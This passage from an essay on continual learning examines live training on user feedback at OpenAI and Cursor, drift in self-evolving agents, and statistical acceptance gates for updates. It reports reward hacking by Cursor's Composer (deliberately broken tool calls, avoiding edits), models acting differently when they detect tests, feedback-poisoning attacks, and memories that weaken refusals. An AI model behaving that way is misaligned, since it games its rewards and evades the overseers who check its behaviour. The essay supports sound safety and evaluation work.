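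In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were also above average where users had apparently come to believe something false, but below average where they had acted on the chatbot's advice and often regretted it. These results suggest that a canary of 100,000 conversations might include dozens of severe cases, and that their ratings could improve the candidate's results. They don't prove that people prefer harmful answers, because the classifier makes mistakes and users who leave ratings aren't typical.

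The outcome depends on how a company uses the ratings. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite harmful answers. The model had learned to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, but choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common harmful ones were.

### What Lyft measured and OpenAI didn't

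Lyft trained its algorithm on drivers' earnings and also judged it on other outcomes, including cancellations and requests that weren't matched with a driver. These outcomes closely reflect what riders and drivers want from the service, they become visible within hours, and the algorithm can't mislead riders about whether a car has arrived.

OpenAI used ratings as a reward in training and as evidence in the A/B test, so an error in the ratings affected both. Users rated an answer before they knew whether the advice was good, and the model's words could influence the rating. A larger or longer A/B test would only have measured the same approval more precisely. OpenAI needed a direct measure of sycophancy and a rule to block the release if the result was bad.

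Even a sensible measure can mislead a company that uses it alone. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues describe support agents at the digital bank Nubank. They note that an agent can raise its satisfaction score by passing difficult customers to human staff, so they also track the share of problems that customers solve without staff. In A/B tests of five agents, satisfaction rose for all five and this share rose for four.

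The refund shop could judge its canary by the false payments and wrongful refusals that staff later confirm, reported separately for groups such as first-time customers. To detect slow changes, it could keep 5% of customers on the January policy for three months. This would provide 9,000 requests for comparison, enough to detect a rise in false payments from 4% to 5% that weekly checks against the previous version might miss.

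## Cursor's coding models, retrained several times a day on user reactions

Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models, has trained two of those models on users' live reactions, releasing new versions several times a day. The company began with a model that completes code as people type, then applied the method to an agent that edits files and runs commands. Each update changes the weights of a neural network, whereas Lyft's matching algorithm, which also learns continuously, adjusts simple estimates that engineers can inspect.

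### When the Tab model should stay silent

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the model, which handles more than 400 million requests a day, learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions.

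Wrong suggestions distract people, and sometimes the code so far contains too little information to predict what comes next. One remedy is a second model that hides suggestions people probably won't accept. In 2022, the rival product GitHub Copilot had such a filter, which used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion with a score below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to stay silent. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

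0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only if p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so in the second case it is better to suggest nothing. The same design works for any threshold t if acceptance earns 1 − t and rejection earns −t. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of a suggestion and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

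The reward measures only whether people accept a suggestion. Code with a security flaw that the programmer overlooks earns the full 0.75.

### Why the training data must be fresh

Cursor trains the model with a policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that earned a high reward and lowers the probability of those that earned a low one. The direction of the update is

average of (reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action)

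The gradient shows how to change each weight to make the action more likely. The average must be over actions sampled from the policy being trained, but once an update changes the weights, the actions already logged come from a different policy. Importance ratios can only partly correct for this.

Cursor therefore releases each new checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, and collects user reactions to it before the next training step. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which users send roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

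The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would accept 32% of the new model's 79, which is still about 25, and rejected suggestions would fall from 75 to 54. Users got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions, although the post doesn't explain how Cursor made the comparison.

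### Composer's five-hour cycle

A bad Tab suggestion has no effect until someone accepts it, but Composer, Cursor's agent, edits code and runs commands itself. Before release, Cursor trains it in simulated coding environments. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two phases of training for Composer 2: further training to improve its knowledge of code, then large-scale reinforcement learning. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor also trains Composer on live use.

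Their reason is that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor adds, as a second reason, that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in training than in production. This favours learning from real use, but also makes tests in simulated environments less trustworthy.

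Each live training cycle has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint and converts their reactions into rewards.
2. The training program uses these rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
3. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of real-world software engineering.
4. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint through Auto, the setting that leaves the choice of model to Cursor.

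The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues say this speed keeps the data almost fully on-policy, and that older data would increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency fell by 10.3%. The post gives no sample sizes or confidence intervals. Faster responses may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied messages. Edit survival is probably a better measure than a thumbs-up, because programmers have to work with the code afterwards, but they can also keep an edit whose flaws they haven't noticed.

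The test before release is an acceptance gate, but Cursor doesn't state its error probability. At one checkpoint every five hours, the company would run about 1,750 tests a year. If a checkpoint worse than its predecessor had a 5% chance of passing, up to 88 worse checkpoints a year could be released on average. Small losses could also accumulate unnoticed, because a benchmark of 1,000 tasks can't reliably detect a drop of 0.1 percentage points.

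The benchmark can also become contaminated. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* reports that an old copy of the company's codebase accidentally entered the training data, which gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench. Cursor removed the data for future models.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. Researchers call this reward hacking.

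The first involved tool calls, which the agent uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make an invalid call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then received no penalty for the failure.

Suppose a success earns 1, a failure earns −1, and the agent has a 30% chance of solving a task. An honest attempt then earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call is discarded and counts as 0. Each penalty for an honest failure makes the agent less likely to try and more likely to make a broken call, which is never penalized. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. The post doesn't say how the company discovered the problem.

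The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. A good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse option, however rarely the agent edited. Without intervention, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the editing rate, though the post doesn't give the formula.

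In both cases, the agent had learned to do something that training could not penalize. Tab has such an option by design. Showing no suggestion earns 0, and the model should do that when a suggestion has less than a 25% chance of being accepted. But Composer's users had asked for work, so avoiding it was a failure. The refund shop would create the same incentive if it trained only on settled claims, because an agent could then avoid bad scores by leaving claims unsettled and asking customers for more photographs.

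### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more to exploit, including every step that turns user behaviour into a reward. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with, because real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. Each attempted hack then helps developers find a flaw to fix.

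This argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, as the post itself says, and in both hacks it didn't. Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions may well have annoyed users, but training still favoured these behaviours. The post credits Cursor's monitoring, not users' complaints, with exposing the second hack.

Monitoring can also expose cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company removes a feature from a program and the model has to write it again. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file, worked out its format and recovered the deleted function's signature (its inputs and outputs). In another, it turned compiled Java bytecode back into readable code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found both cases with monitoring agents before any user was involved.

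Real users expose some failures that a simulation would miss, especially ones they notice quickly. They are less useful for catching a security flaw that nobody discovers for months, or behaviour that people enjoy, like the flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update. When a reward hack appears in live training, customers have to deal with it until the company fixes it.

Feedback will also slow down as agents take on longer tasks. Composer's users usually respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background for hours before anyone looks. That feedback will be clearer, because people will be judging a finished result, but there will be less of it. Cursor is also exploring versions for individual organizations, which would have fewer users to reveal a fault.

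### Which limits the loop contains

The two posts on live training mention some of the methods that could limit harm, but not others:

| Method | What the posts describe |
|---|---|
| Human approval | Tab's users accept or reject each suggestion; Composer's users oversee its work |
| Acceptance gate | Composer's test suites, with no stated error probability |
| Live comparison | An A/B test of Composer 1.5, but no statement that every checkpoint gets one |
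| Monitoring | The share of Composer's responses that contain edits |
| Cap on each update | Not mentioned |
| Fixed reference policy | Not mentioned |
| Old behaviour where data are scarce | Not mentioned |
| Shield | Not mentioned |
| Canary deployment or automatic rollback | Not mentioned |

Cursor may use methods it doesn't describe. Clipping is common in reinforcement learning for language models, and a system that can release a checkpoint within hours can probably restore an old one just as quickly.

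The most important omission may be a fixed reference policy, a version of the model that people have tested thoroughly. Fresh data makes each training step more reliable, but collecting it requires frequent releases, which leave little time to check each checkpoint for rare or delayed harm. Regularly comparing new checkpoints with the reference would show how far the model had moved since that testing.

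### Learning from messages instead of clicks

Three research systems also train weights on experience from deployment, using richer feedback than an accepted suggestion. They are Dong and colleagues' method of turning written lessons into weights, the *CLaaS* system for updating a running model, and a method that learns from users' next messages, which Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, describe. Each was a test on small models:

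| System | Source of feedback | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Game transcripts | Frozen Lake games won, 1.7-billion-parameter model | 7.3% | 31.1% |
| *CLaaS* | An automatic verifier | Rules followed under attack, 8-billion-parameter model | 27.2% | 75.2% |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Users' next messages | AlpacaEval win rate, 8-billion-parameter model | 49.3% | 51.9% |

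In Frozen Lake, the agent must cross a three-by-three grid that contains two holes, without knowing the rules. Lessons from a larger model raised the small model's success rate to only 22.7%, and lessons from its own games helped more. When Dong and colleagues trained the model on its own new answers, its ability to follow unrelated instructions hardly changed, but training it on answers from a copy that had the lessons in its prompt made that ability clearly worse. They always used the final checkpoint of each round, so the experiment had no acceptance gate.

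*CLaaS* tested an agent against another language model that kept changing how it tried to make the agent break its rules. After training on 100 scenarios, the agent followed the rules in 75.2% of cases with the best learning method and 49.0% with PPO, compared with 24.1% for an agent that only had earlier examples in its prompt. The system needs less data because it reuses each conversation in several updates. With a simpler learning method, performance improved as the limit on reuse was raised to 25 updates, but training collapsed at a limit of 50.

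Kleine Buening and colleagues use a person's reply to judge the answer before it. Suppose a user wants a plain yes or no to the question of whether water is wet, the model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains. The method shows the model the complaint and recalculates the probability of every token in its original answer. The learning signal for each token is

log(probability with the reply / probability without it)

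If the probability of continuing after "YES" falls from 0.6 to 0.06, the signal is −2.3, and training makes the extra words less likely. If the user changes the subject, the probabilities hardly move, so the model learns almost nothing.

The 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 14,000 real conversations selected because they contained feedback, improved on all five main measures. On a random sample of conversations, the gains were smaller, and its score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. The experiment shows that users' replies contain useful information, but it doesn't show that live training on them is safe, because the conversations came from older GPT models.

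### When users supply harmful feedback

Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish benign learning signals from adversarial ones. In the refund shop, an honest customer or a fraudster might write, "You should have refunded me without asking for a photo." Either way, the request for a photo looks less appropriate in hindsight, and training makes it rarer.

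Under the idealized assumptions of Kleine Buening and colleagues' theory, the method increases the reward of whoever is talking to the model. That is desirable when the user is honest, but the method would also increase a fraudster's reward. They suggest adding principles to the prompt used to interpret the feedback, but they don't test this against an attacker.

A model can also change quickly. In one experiment with a simulated user who preferred short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed too. All the feedback came from one user, so a single attacker would have less influence on a model shared by millions than this user did.

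The attacker could still supply most of the feedback in a rare situation. Suppose a little-used programming library appears in 2,000 Tab suggestions per training round, and the attacker uses fake accounts to accept 10,000 insecure suggestions for it. That is only 0.04% of 25 million requests, but five times the number of real reactions for that library. However, the attacker can only accept suggestions that Tab already makes. A system that learns from messages has less of this protection, because a message can describe new behaviour.

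The success of *CLaaS* against attacks doesn't solve this problem. In its experiments the attacker wrote the messages, but a verifier that the attacker didn't control decided whether the agent had followed the rules, so the attacks became useful training examples. If the attacker had also controlled the reward, the same training could have taught the agent to break the rules.

Filters may miss such feedback because it arrives gradually. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that a company that fine-tunes a model for a customer can inspect the whole training set at once, while an attacker can feed a continually learning agent one harmless-looking example at a time. One countermeasure it describes is not to train on outputs that a monitor has rejected. The refund shop could also limit how much any one customer, or group of linked accounts, contributes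 to an update.

### When a safety evaluation expires

A safety evaluation normally examines one fixed version of a model. Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that the result loses its validity if the model then keeps learning. Evaluators test one model, but users soon encounter another. The essay, from the AI Governance Initiative in Oxford, describes three ways in which a coding assistant might change:

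- It learns about software vulnerabilities from legitimate security researchers and becomes more capable of helping an attacker.
- It becomes less likely to refuse, because most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose.
- It learns to recognize the style of safety tests and behaves more cautiously in them than elsewhere.

The second change can happen without an attack. Suppose 95 of 100 people who push back against a refusal are honest and five are criminals. If the assistant gives in, all 100 are satisfied, so training on their reactions doesn't teach it to refuse the five.

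Cursor's cycle is slightly easier to test than this hypothetical assistant, because each checkpoint stays fixed until the next release. Automatic tests can finish before then, but a careful outside evaluation can't. If it took two weeks, its results would apply to a model 67 checkpoints old.

Oxford AIGI proposes several remedies but concedes that none is fully developed. One is a limit on drift, which would require a new evaluation whenever the model moved too far from the tested version. As with trust regions, a developer can measure that distance only on a sample of conversations, which may not include the rare cases where the model's behavior changed most.

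Detailed logs of what the model learned in each update would help investigators find the cause of a fault, but wouldn't prevent it. Investigators would also need automatic tools to analyze them, since one Composer cycle uses billions of tokens. Retesting would catch changes that the tests measure, provided the model doesn't train on the tests and learn only to pass them.

The essay also suggests keeping safety behaviour in a part of the model that doesn't learn. Today's networks have no such boundary, so an update meant to improve coding can weaken refusals. Another proposal is to inspect the model's internal workings after every update. If researchers knew which 50 features produced refusals, they could check those directly instead of trying thousands of prompts. However, current methods for finding these features mostly rely on the model staying the same.

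### Bounded and unbounded updates

The essay on continual learning and alignment calls updates unbounded if they can move an agent arbitrarily far from the version developers tested before release. Bounded updates keep it within some distance of that version. The essay treats the distinction as a matter of degree and considers the risks much greater when updates are unbounded and also impossible to read, as changes to weights usually are.

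Small changes add up, so a cap on each update doesn't limit the total change. At Cursor's pace, a cap of 0.001 in total variation distance per checkpoint would still let updates replace the old behaviour completely in about seven months. A limit measured from a fixed version does bound the total, but it also stops useful learning once the limit is reached, until developers have thoroughly tested a newer version and made it the reference.

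The posts on live training mention no such bound for Tab or Composer. The tests before each Composer release limit losses on the skills they measure, but other behaviour could drift. The essay suggests adding a little training on the model's intended character before each redeployment, which might counteract some of the drift but wouldn't bound it.

According to the essay, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release agents with unbounded, unreadable updates to the public, and will probably keep them mostly internal while releasing fixed snapshots as often as they can test them thoroughly. But if freely available agents with unbounded updates turned out to be much more capable, competition could push companies to release their own.

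### Do frontier laboratories update weights from live use?

In January 2026, Oxford AIGI wrote that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, did not yet learn continually at scale. Laboratories collected user feedback but used it to train separate versions, which they tested before release.

On 14 August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its acquisition of the company. SpaceX's AI division, SpaceXAI, develops the Grok frontier models. Cursor helped train Grok 4.5 on trillions of tokens of Cursor's data, including interactions between programmers and agents. User behaviour therefore already shapes a frontier model, but that doesn't mean the model's weights change while people use it.

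The Grok 4.5 announcement describes training before release and mentions no live updates. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* likewise describes a sequence of training stages followed by safety tests before and after release. Cursor attributes Grok 4.7's improvements to a larger base model and longer reinforcement learning. Even the launch post for Composer 2.5 discusses only simulated tasks, so it doesn't show whether the five-hour cycle continued with that version.

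Composer is thus the closest public example of a frontier developer's product that has learned in this way. None of these announcements describes using the method for Grok, but that doesn't rule it out, and Oxford AIGI notes that companies disclose little about how often they update their models.

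## Agents that rewrite their own prompts, memories and skills

Cursor's loop changes a model's weights, while other agents learn by rewriting their own prompts, memories and skills. These agents can change themselves dozens of times a day, and an acceptance gate may be the only check on the changes.

### How harmless experience weakens refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean self-improvement that goes wrong without an attacker. They studied changes to an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow. In one memory experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on a standard set of programming problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies that had helped. Beforehand, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With its own strategies in the prompt, it refused only 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded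 rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent didn't refuse the remaining 25%, but those requests still failed.

In another memory experiment, similar to the refund shop, researchers wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of earlier actions and feedback followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the company. A service agent can learn this way to offer refunds nobody requested. A medical agent told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. The experiment shows that agents copy such patterns, but not how often real histories contain them, because the researchers wrote the histories themselves.

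Agents that wrote and reused their own tools created potential security holes in over 76% of cases. When they looked for tools on the internet, they failed to reject malicious ones nearly 93% of the time.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, isolated the effect of harmless experience. Seven models with frozen weights did ordinary web tasks or household chores, stored lessons from them, and then received harmful requests. With a memory built in advance, all seven complied more often on all three safety benchmarks. The researchers also tested a memory that grew during use, and compared it with extra instructions of the same length, in case a longer prompt was the real cause. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, these shares of attacks succeeded:

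| Model | No memory | Harmless memories | Extra instructions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which a memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. For GPT-4o on the browser tasks, 95% of these cases involved memories about how to get a task done, with no guidance on when to stop. In the other 5%, the memory mainly corrected the format of the output, so a task that had failed now worked. Cases of this second kind made up 39% for Claude on household tasks, so part of the increase there came from greater competence rather than weaker caution.

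Retrieving more memories at a time made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless. Storing refusals as well reduced the harm, but the agents then refused more harmless requests, which in the shop would mean turning away honest customers.

A gate that scores new memories only on ordinary refund requests could accept all of these changes, because the memories may well help with those requests. To detect the loss, the gate also needs to test requests that the agent should refuse and score them separately.

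### Why "keep it if the score rises" fails

Most self-improving agents propose an edit, which the system scores on a set of test tasks and keeps if it beats the current version. Researchers call this greedy acceptance.

Random error alone can make a harmful edit look like an improvement. Suppose an edit lowers the agent's true score by 5 points, and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points. The edit will still look better than the current version 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of 2.6 points in those cases. If the agent proposes four such edits with independent errors, at least one will look like an improvement half the time.

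Bad proposals are common enough to matter. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models propose four rewrites of their own instructions per round. The first rewrite of a one-sentence prompt often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were better than the version they would replace.

Reusing the same test tasks makes the error persist. The loop accepts an edit that happens to suit those tasks and records its inflated score as progress. After 20 rounds with 16 test tasks, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 separate tasks. With 256 test tasks, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In another experiment with 16 test tasks, a model started from an already competent prompt. Its score at sorting bank customers' questions by topic rose 14.1 points, but its real accuracy didn't change.

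Hu and Tang recommend scoring the starting prompt and the current one on 64 tasks that the gate never uses. This removes the average bias from the reported gain, although a single estimate is still typically off by about 6 points.

An average can also rise while the agent loses abilities it already had. In *SAGE*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how many previously solved tasks an accepted edit broke. Across five benchmarks and four models, greedy acceptance broke between 2.4% and 45.6% of them, but the edits fixed enough other tasks for the average to rise.

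### SAGE: counting wins and losses task by task

SAGE runs the current skill file and the edited one on the same tasks. A task that only the edited version solves is a win, and one that only the current version solves is a loss. Ties don't count. If the edit made no difference, each win or loss would be like the toss of a fair coin, so the gate calculates how often coin tosses would produce at least as many wins:

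- Five wins and three losses would happen by chance 36% of the time, so the gate rejects the edit at the usual 5% level.
- Eight wins and no losses would happen 0.4% of the time, so the edit passes this test.

Greedy acceptance would keep both edits. The user can also make a loss count for more than a win. With equal weights, the test uses a fair coin, which would give at least eight wins in nine 2% of the time. If a loss counts double, the test uses a coin that lands on wins two times out of three, and the probability rises to 14%. A separate cap limits the share of solved tasks that an edit may break.

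SAGE broke fewer solved tasks than greedy acceptance in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark, and the same number in the other. With DeepSeek-V4 on LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark, greedy acceptance broke 36.5% of solved tasks and SAGE broke none. A gate that rejected every change would also break none, but SAGE had a higher final score than greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations, by 8.7 points on average. Comparing wins and losses without the significance test accounted for 6.2 of those points. The results tables give no margins of error.

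The 5% level applies to a single comparison on fresh tasks. Wang and colleagues reuse validation tasks across edits and acknowledge that SAGE doesn't control the error rate over a whole run.

### TRUST: limiting the share of bad updates

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, set a limit for the whole run. Their gate, TRUST, controls what they call the false evolution rate:

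false evolution rate = expected value of (accepted updates that lose at least ε) / (all accepted updates)

Here ε is the smallest loss the user will not tolerate, and the rate is defined as zero if the gate accepts no updates. In the experiments, ε was 10 points and the limit on the rate was 30%, so on average up to 30% of accepted updates could cause a loss of 10 points or more.

The test works like a series of bets against the claim that the candidate is at least 10 points worse than the deployed version. The gate starts with 1 dollar and runs both versions on one task at a time. If it stakes half its money each time, the money changes as follows:

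| Result on the task | Money multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Only the candidate succeeds | 1.61 |
| Both succeed or both fail | 1.06 |
| Only the deployed version succeeds | 0.50 |

With these odds, the bets make no profit on average if the candidate really is 10 points worse. In that case, the money has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100 dollars. This holds even if the gate checks after every task, so the gate can accept the candidate as soon as the money reaches 100 dollars. Ten wins in a row are enough. So are 86 ties in a row, because the candidate only has to show that it isn't 10 points worse, not that it is better.

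The target depends on an error budget. With a 30% limit and 30 rounds, each round normally uses one percentage point of the budget, which gives a target of 100 dollars in the first round. After one acceptance, the permitted error for the next test doubles to 2% and the target falls to 50 dollars, because one bad update would then be at most half of all accepted updates. In general, a bad update that follows k acceptances can add at most 1/(k + 1) to the bad share, and multiplying this by the permitted error gives exactly the amount of the budget that the round uses. The rounds never use more than 30 points in total, so the false evolution rate never exceeds 30%.

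A language model can shift more of the budget to promising candidates. If the model judges them badly, the agent may miss improvements, but the guarantee still holds. TRUST also makes the odds slightly worse for tasks that earlier rounds have used, to correct for overfitting. The user has to choose how large this correction is, and the guarantee fails if the correction is too small.

Gao and colleagues tested the gate with two models on multi-step questions, reading comprehension and programming, in five runs of 30 rounds each. Greedy acceptance let in updates that brought no improvement on separate test tasks 45.59% of the time, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. The largest performance drop in a run averaged 5.0 points with greedy acceptance and 0.05 with TRUST.

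The final scores differed much less. The agents gained 24.8 points on average with TRUST and 23.6 with greedy acceptance, though greedy acceptance did better in two of the six settings. TRUST accepted only 11% to 21% of the candidates that were real improvements, compared with 38% to 60% for greedy acceptance. Two gates that limited the chance of making even one mistake in the whole run accepted almost nothing.

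TRUST's guarantee permits any number of small losses. When ε is 10, an update that lowers performance by 9 points doesn't count as a false update, and the next update starts from that lower level.

### TAME: why the comparison point matters

Hamm and Zhang (2026), in *TAME*, describe acceptance gates by four choices, whose initials form the name:

- The tolerance is how far the score for any one category of task may fall.
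- The anchor is the level with which the gate compares each category. It can be the current version's level, the starting version's, or the best level so far.
- The margin is how much the average must rise.
- The evaluation data can be a test set that the agent also sees, or hidden tasks from which the gate releases only "accept" or "reject".

A candidate must raise the average by at least the margin, and no category may fall more than the tolerance below its anchor. Greedy acceptance is the special case with no margin and no category check. SAGE and TRUST both compare a candidate with the current version.

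If each category's score is compared only with the current version's, losses can add up. Each accepted update may lower a category's score by the full tolerance, and the next comparison starts from that lower score. After k updates, the score can be k times the tolerance below where it started. The check on the average doesn't prevent this if another category gains enough each time to offset the loss.

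Suppose the shop uses a tolerance of 2 points and a margin of 0.5 points. Each update lowers the share of damage claims settled correctly by 2 points, and raises the share for late parcels by 3. The average rises by 0.5 points, so every update passes:

| Updates accepted | Damage claims | Late parcels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| 1 | 88% | 53% | 70.5% |
| 5 | 80% | 65% | 72.5% |
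| 10 | 70% | 80% | 75% |
| 15 | 60% | 95% | 77.5% |

When the starting version is the anchor, the gate accepts the first update but rejects the second, which would lower the score on damage claims to 86%, below the 88% limit.

In practice the gate has only estimates of these levels. If every estimate is within e of the truth, the proof for a fixed starting anchor takes three steps:

1. The estimate of the starting level is at most e below the true starting level.
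2. The gate accepted the current version only because its estimate was no more than the tolerance below the starting estimate.
3. The current version's true level is at most e below its own estimate.

The true loss is therefore at most the tolerance plus 2e. No step of the derivation depends on the number of updates, so this limit holds however many there are.

The estimates need a lot of data. Suppose the shop considers one update a week and wants 95% confidence that the limit holds all year for both types of claim. With 1,000 fresh claims of each type every week, e is 6.7 points, so damage claims could fall as much as 15.4 points below January's level. The shop could instead keep one hidden set of 10,000 claims of each type and reuse it until the gate has accepted ten updates, which lowers e to 4.9 points and the limit to 11.9 points. This works only if the agent learns nothing about the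 hidden claims beyond each decision to accept or reject.

Using the best level so far as the anchor also protects later gains, but it blocks more updates. In one of Hamm and Zhang's constructed examples, a category rises from 50% to 80%, and each later update then lowers it by 1.9 points while improving another category. The three anchors end with these results:

| Anchor | Final level of the category | Final average |
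|---|---|---|
| Current version | 32.5% | 65.0% |
| Starting version | 49.6% | 57.8% |
| Best level so far | 78.1% | 45.8% |

The stricter anchors lower average performance a lot here, so the choice depends on whether the shop can accept a loss in one category for a gain in another. It couldn't accept a loss that made the agent more likely to reveal other customers' addresses, for example.

### What happened with a real model

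Hamm and Zhang also had Qwen3-4B rewrite a prompt it used for six categories of mathematics problem. They chose problems where a change that helped one category often hurt another. Each run had 50 decisions, and they counted a category as lost if its score fell more than 20 points below its starting value in any deployed version.

Without a check on categories, the agent lost a category in 13 of 30 runs. With the starting level or the best level as the anchor, it lost none in 30 runs. In one of the 13 runs, the first accepted edit raised the average from 39% to 61% while geometry fell from 29% to 8%. In all 13 runs, the lost category recovered enough by the end that it no longer counted as lost, so testing only the final prompt would have missed these losses. In a live product, customers would have used the faulty versions before the recovery.

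The check against the current version also lost no category in 15 runs, but each run had only about four accepted edits, too few for small losses to add up. The evidence that they can add up comes from simulations with 300 decisions and strong conflict between categories. In those simulations, the check against the current version lost a category in 20% to 58% of runs, while the check against the fixed starting anchor lost one in under 1%.

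The gates in the Qwen experiment used smaller margins than the theorems require. With the full margin and 100 test tasks per category, the simulated gates accepted one edit in 18,000 runs. With 20,000 tasks per category and moderate conflict, the gate with the starting anchor achieved 86% of the gain possible with perfect measurement.

These limits apply only to categories that somebody measures. Hamm and Zhang also point out that an edit can remove one of several safeguards against the same failure without changing any score. If both the shop's prompt and a stored rule require a photograph, an edit that deletes the rule will pass every test but leave the shop dependent on the prompt alone.

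### Certificates that stay valid under constant checking

An agent that learns continuously also checks its results continuously, but ordinary significance tests assume a sample size chosen in advance. If the shop checks the results every day and stops as soon as they are significant at the 5% level, it will accept a useless change much more than 5% of the time. Anytime-valid tests, such as the betting tests in TRUST, keep their stated error rate however often the shop checks.

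*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes an agent designed around this kind of test. The base model stays frozen, and the agent can change only its instructions, tools, memory and a small component that chooses between strategies. After each round, the system records its decision and how much of a fixed error budget it has used, so an auditor can reconstruct why a change was accepted. If the evidence is too weak, the system returns "no solution found", as in the 2015 confidence test. The budget for edits to the agent's instructions and tools limits the chance of accepting even one bad edit, which is stricter than TRUST's limit on the share of bad edits.

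On 52 software repair tasks, the full system raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with a GPT model. These results come from single runs. Sengupta left out the gate for edits to instructions and tools during the live runs because it took too long, so they aren't evidence that this gate works. Sengupta describes it as an open conjecture that the theoretical guarantees still hold when an agent generates its own data.

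### Do strict gates produce better agents?

Hu and Tang's results contradict the higher final scores reported for SAGE and TRUST. They wrote down their hypotheses before running the experiment, then compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules on four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each. None of the stricter rules did better overall. With 16 test tasks:

- A rule that used data from earlier runs to judge how far to trust a measured gain ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, with a standard error of 1.1.
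- A rule that chose the best edit on half the tasks and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points below, with a standard error of 1.2.
- An ordinary significance test, the same as SAGE's with equal weights, ended 7.4 and 12.3 points below on the two question-sorting settings.

The last result is unsurprising with only 16 tasks. The smallest result that reaches the 5% level is five wins and no losses, which is a measured gain of 31 percentage points, and few real improvements are that large.

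Hu and Tang suggest that reusing test tasks can also make greedy acceptance stricter than it looks. Suppose the current prompt's true accuracy is 70%, but it scored 80% on the test tasks by luck. A new prompt with a true accuracy of 75% must score above 80% to be accepted, so the lucky score has the same effect as requiring a margin of improvement. Their data fit this explanation, but they didn't test it directly.

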